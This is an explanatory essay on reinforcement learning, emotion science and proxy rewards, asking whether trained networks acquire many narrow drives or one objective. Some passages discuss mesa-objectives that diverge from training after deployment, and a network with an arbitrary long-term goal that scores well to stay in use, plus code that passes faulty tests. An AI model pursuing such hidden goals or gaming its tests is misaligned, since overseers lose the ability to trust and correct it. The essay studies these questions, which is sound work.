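# What the science of emotion predicts about the drives that reinforcement learners acquire

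## What are reward, value, drives and emotions?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Engineers have used it to teach programs backgammon and chess, and AI companies now use it to shape the behaviour of large language models. The method grew out of a century of experiments on how animals learn. Neuroscientists now use its mathematics to describe parts of the brain, and some researchers treat emotions as quick estimates of value that spare an animal from having to think through every consequence.

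If those researchers are right, their work may have implications for machines. Animals pursue food, warmth, company and safety, not reproductive success as such, even though evolution selected them for it. A program that learns from reward might likewise end up with a collection of narrow motivations, each attached to something that accompanied reward. Or it might end up with a single overall goal. To ask which, we need a few terms that psychology, biology and computer science use differently.

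### Reward and value

A simple example is a small robot in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a charging dock just past C. The robot's control program is the *agent*. Its *actions* are to roll forward or, on square A only, to leave by a side door that leads to a weak charger. Reaching the dock brings a reward of 10, the side door brings 2, and every other step brings 0. A *policy* is a rule, such as "always roll forward", that sets how likely the agent is to take each action on each square.

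Reward is immediate. *Value* is the total future reward that the agent can expect from where it stands, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the state (the robot's square), r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ for the one after, and E stands for the average over anything left to chance. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and a policy of always rolling forward, the three squares have these values:

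- V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1
- V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- V(C) = 10

The first step out of A gives no reward, but A has a value of 8.1, so an agent that compares values passes up the side door's reward of 2. This choice depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0.4, the walk from A to the dock is worth only 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, so the agent takes the side door.

Neighbouring values have to fit together. The value of B should equal the reward for the step to C plus the discounted value of C, and it does: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A beginner's estimates do not fit, and the size of the misfit is the *prediction error*:

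r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the square the robot left, s′ the square it reached and r the reward on the way. Temporal difference learning, the standard rule, corrects V(s) by some fraction of this error after every step. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the fraction is one half. On the first walk nothing changes until the dock, where the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the estimate for C rises to 5. On the second walk the step from B to C gives an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, although that step carries no reward at all, and B rises to 2.25.

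| After walk | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| very many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The value learned at the dock spreads back one square per walk. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that if value suddenly rises, and the rise was predictable, then the earlier states were undervalued. Once the estimates are right, every error is zero and learning stops. If someone then unplugs the dock, the last step produces an error of 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

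The robot kept three numbers and adjusted them without using a map, which is *model-free* valuation. A *model-based* learner would keep a map of the corridor and calculate the 8.1 by reasoning forward from A. Using stored numbers takes almost no computation, but they become outdated when the environment changes. If the dock is unplugged, the model-free robot has to walk there to discover the change.

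*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea that prediction errors drive learning to animal experiments such as Leon Kamin's on blocking. Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing new about the second cue, because the first already predicted the outcome and left no error to learn from. In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward did not come, and no differently when a fully expected one arrived. Later work showed that stimulating dopamine neurons in rats was enough to undo blocking.

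This is good evidence that some part of the brain computes something close to the formula above, but weaker evidence that the brain relies on a single running total of value. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and the responses of many do not look like prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa count the assumption of a single value function among the limits of the classical model.

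### Fitness, taste and learned tastes

In an animal, at least three different things could pass for "what it is after", and sweetness shows them separately.

Evolution selects for fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants and relatives that a trait brings about. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) points out that organisms cannot observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, so no animal can learn from it directly. But evolution can favour animals whose bodies reward them for things that raised fitness in the past, such as eating sweet foods. According to *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis*, sweetness reliably signalled energy-rich foods such as fruit and honey when the next meal was uncertain. The preference is innate, and *Sweet Taste Signaling* places its appearance very early in mammalian development, well before a young animal could have learned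 about calories.

So a sweet taste acts as reward, and the animal also learns the value of particular foods during its life. *The Role of Post-Ingestive Feedback in the Development of an Enhanced Appetite* explains that the built-in responses carry information only about broad categories of food. They also do not always match what a food does to the body. Glucose and fructose are both sweet, but rats and mice that have drunk both come to strongly prefer the taste of glucose. *Learning of food preferences* describes how animals also quickly learn to avoid the flavour of a food that made them ill.

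Calorie-free sweeteners pull these things apart. A diet drink still tastes sweet, so part of the reward arrives, while the energy that made sweetness worth rewarding does not. (Only part, because taste is not the whole of food reward. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* treats sweetness in the mouth and nutrient signals after swallowing as partly separate contributions, so "taste is the reward" is a simplification, if a handy one.)

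### The same levels in a neural network

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a simple example of a neural network that learns to write software. The network's reward for each attempt is the number of test cases the code passes plus a grade from a reward model, a second network that scores the work.

| | Animal | Coding network |
|---|---|---|
| What selection favours | fitness | high expected total reward across the training tasks |
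| What arrives after acting | sweet taste, signals from the gut | the score for this attempt |
| What the learner comes to pursue | particular foods | not settled by the two rows above |

The top row is the *training objective*, which is what the training process selects for, whether or not the trained network pursues it. The developers' intention is not in the table and may differ from all three rows. The developers want working programs, but if some test cases contain mistakes, a network that also passes the faulty tests will score higher than one that only writes correct code.

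The bottom row is the difficult one. Textbooks often say that a reinforcement learning agent's goal is to maximise reward. That is a fine definition of the problem, but it is a guess about what ends up inside a trained network, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the robot is back on square A and stores only a preference number for each action. Both numbers are zero, so it picks each action half the time. It rolls on and eventually collects 10, and its average so far is 6. With a step size of 0.1, a standard update raises the preference for rolling on by 0.1 × (10 − 6) × 0.5 = 0.2 and lowers the other by the same amount. The chance of rolling on goes from 50 to about 60 per cent. Nothing in the program now stands for reward. The preferences determine only how often each action occurs, and adding 1,000 to both would leave the behaviour unchanged. Reinforcement learning for language models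 mostly uses more elaborate versions of this rule. A large network might still represent reward internally and pursue it, but the rule does not require that.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses trained networks that themselves search among possible plans or outputs. It calls the objective of such a network the *mesa-objective* (from the Greek for "below") and the objective by which training selected the network the *base objective*. The paper gave the worry about learned goals its standard form, that the two objectives can agree throughout training and diverge afterwards.

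They illustrated the point with evolution and human beings, while warning that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. One weakness is that an animal gets its built-in rewards from evolution and its learned values from its own experience, whereas a single process writes a network's weights throughout training. Another is that an animal senses rewards such as the taste of sugar, while the reward in network training usually goes to the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the network may never receive it as an input. Findings about animal instincts or habits therefore do not automatically apply to networks.

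### Drives and proxies

A *drive* is a disposition that, when active, favours one kind of outcome or action. It may be built in or learned. Hunger is one example. *Willpower, Human and Machine* explains that evolution supplied the author's hunger, and the author worked out that opening the fridge and eating some cheese would satisfy it. Whether a drive is active can depend on the body's state. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but Sotala cites an experiment in which salt-deprived rats began to want the salt before they had tasted it while deprived.

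Drives can be much narrower than hunger. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as anything that favors actions it "believes" will lead to some result, even one as minor as a closing bracket after an opening one. This definition is meant for predicting what a system does, and it doesn't imply that the network contains a component corresponding to the motivation.

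A *proxy* is something that correlated with the training objective during training but may not later. A drive is in the agent and can be aimed at a proxy, which is in the world. For example, sweetness is a proxy for energy, and the liking for sweet things is a drive aimed at that proxy. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, it may head for a door or for something red, and we can't tell which from its training record. In another of their examples, a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that seeks light and an agent that seeks button presses will both press the button as often as they can.

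Learning about the mismatch does not necessarily correct it. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a first-person example in which knowing why evolution supplied a sex drive creates no urge to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

Drives aimed at proxies also take little computation, which is a large part of why it is appealing to predict that learners will acquire them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see any reason not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain has a reason to avoid the injury without doing that calculation.

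### Emotion without the feeling

Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, accept that people ordinarily treat feeling as the central part of an emotion, but they argue that research on animals needs definitions that an observer can check. They discuss Anderson and Adolphs's definition of an emotion as an internal state of the nervous system that causes changes in body, behaviour and thinking, with subjective changes possible but not required. Such a state has four features. It is positive or negative. It varies in intensity, as when a rat switches from freezing to fleeing while a predator approaches. It outlasts its trigger, as when fruit flies stay restless after a series of air puffs, and for longer after more puffs. It also affects behaviour in unrelated situations, so that animals with a recent history of punishment respond differently to an ambiguous signal.

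Edmund Rolls defines emotions more tightly, as the states that rewards and punishers elicit, where a reward is anything an animal will work for. This definition connects emotion directly to reinforcement learning. Paul and Mendl decline to rank the two definitions. The first definition looks easier to apply to a neural network, once "nervous system" becomes "network", because a researcher can look for a lasting internal state that shifts behaviour across many tasks without first determining what the network works for.

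Emotion in this sense is whatever serves that function, and whether a machine could feel something is a separate question. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* reserves "feelings" for conscious experience and uses "affect" for states that may or may not be accompanied by it, which is a sensible distinction here too.

Emotions and drives overlap but differ. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* defines motivation as what starts, directs and sustains goal-directed behaviour, and an emotion as a passing state that changes thinking, body and behaviour together after something important has happened. Hunger raises the value of food, while fear changes the value of many things at once. Sotala gives the example of a person out alone at night who suddenly finds familiar, comfortable routes aversive.

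### Many drives or one objective

Suppose the coding network has finished training and scores very well. It might be a *reward-seeker*, which pursues reward itself and writes good code as a means to it. It might have some almost arbitrary long-term goal and score well because doing so keeps it in use. Or it might have a mixture of drives that together produce the same high score, such as drives to pass tests, to produce whatever the reward model scores highly and to keep brackets tidy. Shard theory, which describes trained agents as bundles of context-bound computations shaped by past reward, predicts something like this mixture. In the simplified setting of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, each of the three can earn the maximum score, so we can't tell from the score alone which one the network is. The follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection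 model*, warns that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

Mixed cases are also possible. An agent could have one general aim and many quick habits that usually serve it, or a few broad drives that only sometimes conflict. The question is whether a capable agent produced by reinforcement learning acquires many drives that each take little computation, one objective, or something in between.

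## How can an emotion replace a long calculation of value?

The work of planning grows quickly with the number of steps. An agent with four possible actions at each step and ten steps to plan has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences to compare. If something rules out two of the four actions at every step, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 remain. Looking only five steps ahead with all four actions available also leaves 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences.

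Dropping actions risks discarding the best plan. If chance alone decided which two actions to drop at each step, the best sequence would survive once in 1,024 attempts. A guide that keeps the right action 90 per cent of the time at each step would preserve the whole sequence about 35 per cent of the time, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time would preserve it about 90 per cent of the time. These figures overstate the danger, since most problems have many plans nearly as good as the best one. The guide must also need little computation, or it will use up what it saves. Some search algorithms discard only branches that cannot contain the best plan, but Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, point out that these algorithms still require a lot of computation and depend on information that people rarely have.

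Quentin Huys works in computational psychiatry, which applies mathematical models of learning and choice to mental illness. He has proposed that emotions could act as the guide. To see how, we need to distinguish several ways of getting from experience to action.

### States, actions and reflexes

In the corridor example, V(A) = 8.1 measures how good it is to be on square A. It does not settle what to do there. For that the robot needs Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. On square A, Q is 8.1 for rolling forward and 2 for the side door. An agent can estimate either quantity in either of two ways:

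| | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|
| V(s), the value of a state | reason forward from the state | look up a number stored for the state |
| Q(s,a), the value of an action in a state | reason forward from the action | look up a number stored for that action in that state |

The model-based calculation applies one equation again and again until the plan ends:

Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

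The reward for the next step is r, and the maximum picks the best action a′ available in the next state s′. With four actions and no shortcuts, this is the calculation that grows to a million sequences. The model-free version adjusts a stored number after each experience by a fraction α of the prediction error:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Stored Q values go out of date just as stored V values do, so a model-free robot would still roll towards an unplugged dock.

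An agent can act even more simply by not using Q at all. In *Pavlovian* responding, a fixed rule links the value of a stimulus directly to a response, so the agent approaches what is good and withdraws from or freezes at what is bad. *Models of morality* describes these responses as automatic and reflexive, and treats them as a third system beside the model-based and model-free ones. A robot that can take four actions on each of 100 squares has to store 400 values of Q, but only 100 values of V if a fixed rule chooses its actions. But the agent responds this way even when doing so does no good.

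Evolution supplies the rule, but an animal can learn during its life which stimuli are good or bad. The values the rule uses don't have to be averages of past experience. The salt-deprived rats that Sotala describes had only had unpleasant experiences of very salty water, so their brains must have worked out its value afresh from their bodies' current needs.

### Deciding what not to think about

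Emotions seem too flexible to come from a lookup table. Psychologists who study *appraisals*, a person's evaluations of what an event means for them, note that the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both cause sadness if the person sees each as the loss of something valued. The two events have almost nothing physical in common, and people can feel sad about a kind of loss that no one has experienced before.

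Huys and Renz (2017) argue in *A Formal Valuation Framework for Emotions and Their Control* that, because of this flexibility, a theory of emotion needs model-based valuation. But a brain with limited resources can't do the full calculation, so it needs *metareasoning*, or deciding what to think about. Huys and Renz suggest that emotions help with this by restricting the behaviours and states that a person considers.

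Sotala reports the view that in sadness, for example, an appraisal of permanent loss produces passivity and disengagement from goals. A person who disengages stops searching through all the sequences of actions that might have brought the lost thing back. This avoids a useless search if the loss really is permanent, but if the appraisal is wrong, the person has stopped looking for a solution that existed.

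A controller still has to decide when to apply each restriction, and Huys and Renz allow for innate, model-free, heuristic and model-based controllers. A person might inherit a tendency to freeze, learn from experience to withdraw during arguments, and decide to calm down before thinking about money. Only some of these routes depend on evolution, which matters for the comparison with machines.

Schreiber and Hallquist (2026), in *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity*, use the idea to explain why people in distress often act rashly. Their fictional example is Ada, who argues with her boyfriend over what to bring to a potluck, feels ashamed and goes for a walk. Her goal changes from watching television to getting rid of the shame, and so do the actions she considers. She passes a bar and, having learned that alcohol relieves shame, goes in and drinks heavily.

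Schreiber and Hallquist propose that a strong negative emotion simplifies such a choice. It limits the person to considering actions that fit the emotion, shifts them from model-based towards model-free valuation, and gives more weight to what worked in similar moods before. It can also cut a simulation short. Ada imagines returning home, pictures shouting, and stops before the couple might make up. Their review proposes hypotheses for testing, and much of the support for them comes from separate studies of stress, planning and reward.

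A computer program can also learn to manage its own thinking. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* treats computations as "mental actions", which leave the outside world unchanged but produce information useful for a decision. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning learned which of these to perform, and its selections were consistent with where people look when they choose. Training alone can therefore produce metareasoning, but this falls short of the prediction about drives, because a procedure for choosing what to compute need not favour any particular outcome.

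### People who stop thinking at a loss

Huys and colleagues tested one such restriction in 2012. They taught 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen with two keys. Each key always led from a given box to the same next box. The volunteers practised until they could reach a target box in nine attempts out of ten. Only after this training did the moves involve money, with each one gaining 140 or 20 pence, losing 20 pence, or losing a large sum.

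Each round, the computer placed the volunteer in a random box and allowed two to eight moves. Eight moves with two keys allow 256 sequences. The task was to earn as much as possible over the whole sequence. On half the rounds, volunteers had to enter their last two to four moves in one go, which forced them to plan.

The large loss was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for a third. Large gains came after these losses. The 140 group always had an equally good route that avoided the large loss, so a person could ignore everything that came after the loss at no cost. In the other two groups, doing so could cost money, and it cost the most in the 70 group.

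The researchers then fitted mathematical models to the choices. In the model of pruning, the value of a move is

payoff + (1 − p) × best value of what follows

where p is the chance that the person stops thinking at that point. The model allows one value of p after a large loss and another after any other move. Take a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140. The pair is worth 40, so it is a good route. If p after a large loss is 0.5, the person values it at −100 + 0.5 × 140 = −30 and stays away.

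In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves (14 of 15 in the 70 group, 12 of 16 in the 100 group and 14 of 15 in the 140 group). A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of choices, while the best model, which included pruning, predicted 91 per cent. A purely model-free model did far worse than the planning models, so the volunteers were planning ahead but cutting their planning short.

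The evidence for pruning remained after allowing for a dislike of losses, which could produce the same choices. Someone who felt the loss of 100 as if it were 240 would value the route at −240 + 140 = −100, exactly as if they had never looked past the loss. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models in which losses could weigh more than gains, and found that volunteers weighed a large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain.

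The tendency to prune was about the same in all three groups, although pruning was harmless in one and cost people money in the other two. The researchers take this as a sign that pruning is a reflex, since people who pruned for its benefits should have done it less where it lost them money. With about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the groups clearly did not differ greatly.

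A second result is at least as relevant to drives, because within one session people acquired a pull towards something that used to go with reward. Moving from box 6 to box 1 cost 20 pence but opened the way to a gain of 140. With two or more moves left, volunteers made this move about 90 per cent of the time. With one move left, the large gain was out of reach and the right choice was a different box that paid 20, yet volunteers still moved to box 1 about 40 per cent of the time. The best model explained this by giving each box a value, acquired through temporal difference learning, that attracted people whether or not the reward was still available.

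It is less clear how far any of this involves emotion. The researchers didn't induce or measure emotions during the task. They found more pruning after large losses in volunteers with more symptoms of depression, though all were within the healthy range. They had also predicted a link with neuroticism but found none. They suspect that the brain chemical serotonin drives the pruning. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* could not settle whether it does, because the study included no neurochemical measurements. The experiment is good evidence that bad outcomes can cut planning short, but only indirect evidence that emotions cause this.

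It also shows that a drive is hard to identify from behaviour. A person who prunes at losses acts much like a person with a strong drive to avoid them, and separating the two took careful modelling.

### Other things an emotion might compute

Restricting a search is only one possible job. Emanuel and Eldar (2023), in *Emotions as computations*, find three classes of computation in the research, which evaluate states, actions and uncertain prospects. They suggest that particular emotions correspond to particular parts of this work:

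| What the computation is for | Emotions |
|---|---|
| evaluating outcomes | pleasure and pain |
| learning to predict outcomes | happiness and sadness |
| guiding one's own actions | frustration and contentment |
| influencing other people's actions | anger and gratitude |
| planning to bring about an uncertain outcome | desire and hope |
| planning to avoid an uncertain outcome | fear and anxiety |

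On this account, fear is plausibly a planning shortcut, but pleasure and frustration have other roles. This pairing of emotions with roles is a proposal based on a review of many studies, some of which would probably fit other pairings too.

Mood offers a different kind of saving. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood sums up whether recent outcomes have been better or worse than expected. It then colours how good the next outcome seems, which changes what a person learns from it. *Navigating Uncertainty* gives a version of the mathematics developed by Eldar and Yael Niv:

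new mood = tanh[m + η(r − Q − m)]

perceived reward = r × bᵐ

Here m is the current mood, η sets how fast it changes, and the function tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. When b is greater than 1, a good mood makes rewards seem larger.

Suppose our robot uses several solar-powered docks. It expects 10 from each, its mood is 0, and both η and its learning fraction are one half. The sun comes out and the first dock gives 12. The surprise raises the robot's mood to tanh(1), about 0.76. The second dock also gives 12, but with b at 1.2 the robot registers 13.8. Its estimate for that dock rises from 10 to 11.9 in one visit, where ordinary learning would have reached only 11. Through a single number, its mood, the surprise at the first dock sped up learning at the second. If the first dock had merely been repaired and the second still gave 10, the same mood would have raised the second estimate to 10.7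 even though that dock hadn't improved. *The pursuit of happiness* notes that such adjustments can make evaluations unstable, and that researchers have used them to model bipolar disorder.

There is decent evidence that mood follows surprises. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* modelled people's happiness as they gambled, using one laboratory dataset, two online datasets and one clinical dataset. Prediction errors had more weight than the gambles' expected values in all four. The model accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in mood in the laboratory and online datasets, and just under half in the clinical one.

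Sotala suggests that the value function is at least partly stored in *affect*, meaning the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept. This is a more careful claim than saying that every positive or negative feeling is a stored value. A person who was once assaulted on a street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there. Someone who fears snakes may come to dread zoos, then any occasion when a friend might suggest going to one. Sotala compares this to how value spreads backwards through the states that precede a reward, as it did from the dock to square A.

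Sotala describes human values as concepts that cover situations in which we previously received rewards, and which we come to value for their own sake. This is close to the prediction that learners acquire many drives, each tied to something that accompanied reward. He finds some support in a DeepMind network trained on Atari games, which represented game states of similar value close together even when they looked different on screen. But a network can organise its states by value and still use all of them to pursue one objective.

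In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav goes further and argues that affect is the only kind of value that drives motivated behaviour. He uses "affect" broadly, for feelings that vary continuously, can be nearly neutral and can have several sources at once. In his account, people picture possible futures, each picture comes with a feeling, and they act to approach the futures that feel better. A researcher with a grant deadline may think of the relief of submitting, the dread of missing the deadline, an unread email and lunch. Futures that seem near and likely influence people more, so the deadline may matter more to the researcher than the distant prospect of winning the grant.

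People need less calculation because they consider only a few futures at a time. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026), a write-up of a talk, reports that Shenhav compared this to a control method for self-driving cars, which plans a short distance ahead, acts and then plans again. Many possible futures never come to mind. For example, a person listening to a talk does not keep deciding to stay, but the thought of walking out mid-sentence would immediately feel terrible. Shenhav's group calls such a possibility an "affective cliff".

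Rosa Cao asked from the audience whether Shenhav's proposal was just reinforcement learning with affect as the thing to maximise. Shenhav agreed that in one sense it was, but said that standard methods assume fixed goals and action values worked out in advance, while his agent needs only the outcomes it currently has in mind. He also argued that two separate value systems would need something else to choose between them.

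If Shenhav is right, hunger, pride and fear of failure all affect behaviour through a single scale of value, so emotion research does not straightforwardly predict a collection of independent drives. One could describe the same person as having dozens of drives or as having one objective, to feel better. The theory can be tested because it predicts that the same representation of an outcome drives both reflexive and deliberate behaviour, whereas Huys's framework allows separate systems to disagree.

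In *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, Gros (2021) disputes the assumption that emotions are crude leftovers that better reasoning would replace. He observes that animals with greater cognitive abilities have more emotional states. Greater intelligence makes more activities possible, and the animal needs some way to divide its time among them. An agent that can plan more might therefore also have more shortcuts, because its problems grow too.

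### Objections from emotion research

All these accounts use the everyday names of emotions, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks their problems start with those names. *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (LeDoux, 2012) proposes that researchers study *survival circuits*, brain systems for defence, nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. These circuits detect a threat or opportunity and give some responses priority over others. They contribute to feelings indirectly, but their function is to manage the situation. The list has no circuit for anger because an animal may attack to protect itself, compete for a mate or catch prey, and LeDoux assigns these kinds of attack to different circuits.

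His objection weakens any argument that infers what an emotion computes from what it feels like. If anything, it supports the claim that animals have many specialised systems for controlling behaviour. But LeDoux's circuits are inherited, and mammals share their core components. Learning gives them new triggers, such as a sound that came before a shock, while the basic responses are already in place. The animal evidence shows that evolution built in many drives, but it leaves open whether a network that starts without such circuits would develop separate drives through training.

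The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that even the familiar basic emotions have circuits of their own. LeDoux summarises her reasons: much of the animal evidence came from electrical stimulation of the brain, which is imprecise; the emotions that researchers identified in animals do not match the human categories; and brain scans show similar areas at work in different human emotions. LeDoux rejects the last argument because two mechanisms can look alike at the resolution of a scan, but he agrees that the evidence for dedicated circuits is weak.

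Emanuel and Eldar's pairing of emotions with computations could still hold despite this if the pairing is about function, because one network of brain areas can perform several functions. But there is less reason to expect each drive to have its own identifiable part in a brain or a trained network. So failing to find a "fear module" would not show that nothing fear-like affects behaviour.

Kent Berridge's work on *wanting* and *liking* is harder to reconcile with the idea that emotion stores value. Liking is close to how pleasant something tastes, and wanting is closer to appetite or craving. They depend on distinct neural processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala concedes that affect may therefore not contain the whole value function. He concentrates on liking because he is looking for the human values that matter, and he doubts that compulsions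 nobody enjoys are among them. That choice is reasonable for his purpose, but it leaves out wanting, which also makes people act.

Shenhav's single scale of value has the same difficulty. If a person can want something without expecting to enjoy it, anticipated pleasure does not explain the action. He could answer that a craving is unpleasant and the person acts to end it, though this makes the theory harder to test. Other evidence suggests there is more than one signal. Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues, in *Emotion and prediction errors*, discuss brain recordings by Heffner and colleagues in which errors in predicting a reward and errors in predicting an emotion had separate neural signatures.

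This supports the prediction about acquired drives more than it supports the theory that inspired the prediction. If wanting and liking can separate, an animal can keep pursuing something that no longer gives it the pleasure it first learned from, much as the volunteers in the pruning experiment kept moving to box 1 when they had nothing more to gain there.

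## When does a limited learner do better with proxy rewards than with its true objective?

The volunteers in the pruning experiment lost money because they were drawn to something that merely used to accompany reward, but they had practised a small task until they knew it well. An animal has only one lifetime to learn where the food is. It can't observe its own fitness, so it may leave more descendants if its rewards come from eating and drinking.

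Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this thought into a problem that a computer can solve. They separate two quantities that reinforcement learning usually treats as one. A *fitness function* F scores a whole life. An internal reward r arrives at every step during that life, and the agent learns to collect as much of it as it can. Evolution or a designer chooses r, and the best choice is

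r⋆ = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's history, everything it observed and did during one life in one environment while learning from r. E averages over the environments the agent might face and over chance events in each, and "arg max" picks the r with the highest average.

One candidate for r, r₀, is fitness itself, given to the agent as it accrues. By definition, r⋆ is the best of a set that includes r₀, so an agent with r⋆ can never have lower expected fitness than the same agent with r₀. Whether its expected fitness is higher depends on the agent, and two agents with different abilities can have different best rewards in the same world.

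*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, quotes a related argument about human preferences by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Someone who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would do strictly better by maximising expected descendants than by also caring about eating and sex. For anyone without that understanding, caring about these intermediate steps has evolutionary value.

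### Why a hungry agent should mind being thirsty

Singh, Lewis and Barto's main example uses a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always has food and another has water. Which corners these are varies between environments but stays fixed throughout an agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and F counts only the steps without hunger. Drinking adds nothing to F, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

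The agents were model-free and learned Q values. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the most fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward based on fitness alone would have the same number twice in each row. The best reward gives a hungry agent 0.04 less on each step when it is also thirsty. The bottom row is less informative because agents spend little time in those states. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04.

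The penalty helps because a beginner rewarded only for eating learns nothing useful until it happens to drink, cross the grid and eat before thirst returns. Neighbouring corners are at least five moves apart, so even an agent that walks straight from the water to the food arrives before thirst returns only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). For opposite corners the figure is 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). A beginner does not walk straight, so it succeeds less often. After a success, value still has to spread back from the food to the water one square at a time, as it did along the robot's corridor. With the penalty, the first drink brings an immediate improvement, so the agent can learn the way to the water before it has ever eaten.

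The penalty for thirst must also be small. A drink that brings relief of 0.04 per step until thirst returns is worth about 0.37 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, which is less than the 0.5 for one meal. At a penalty of 0.4, a drink would be worth 3.7, or more than seven meals. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best reward function did, but those agents ate too seldom.

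The best reward also works for a second reason, unrelated to water. All the agents began with Q values close to zero. If every hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions an agent has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores. A reward that is positive for eating and zero otherwise can't have this effect, which is probably why it did very badly. The fair comparison is therefore with a reward that penalizes hunger but ignores thirst, and the reward with a thirst penalty did better than that one too.

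In this example, water helps in every environment, so a dislike of thirst belongs in the reward that evolution builds in. The location of the water differs between environments, so the agent has to learn it, and its attraction to one particular corner comes from its own experience.

The best reward can be even further removed from fitness. In another experiment, the food was inside two boxes, and it escaped unless the agent ate on the step after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so agents could not gain fitness during that half. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent only 0.01 for a step with a box half open, compared with 0.05 for most other hungry steps. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, so they were ready to eat the food when it appeared. Agents with the best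 fitness-based reward still had to learn to open boxes for food.

This behaviour looks like play. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes either from bodily needs or from things an animal has learned to associate with meeting them. Singh and colleagues recount why most psychologists came to reject this account of curiosity. Children explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring leads to food. A learned reward also loses its appeal unless the original reward keeps following it, but exploring stays appealing without any such pairing. So curiosity is probably built in, even though its link to reproduction is very indirect.

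### Compensating for poor planning

An agent that can plan may have less use for proxy rewards than a slow model-free learner, depending on what its plans leave out. Singh and colleagues built a model-based agent that lived in a grid with three dead-end corridors and ate worms. There was one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and once the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent saw a worm only when standing on it. It could plan any distance ahead with a map learned from experience, but the map kept no record of where it had just looked.

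The researchers searched for the best mixture of two ingredients:

r = 0.147 × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action from two steps ago earns 0.49, while taking one that the agent hasn't tried for twenty steps earns 0.94. The difference is three times the reward for eating a worm.

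In 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 409 worms on average. Agents that moved at random ate 61, and agents rewarded only for eating, which was the true objective, ate 1.1. The last group did so badly because their maps predicted food where they had found it before, and they got stuck acting on those predictions.

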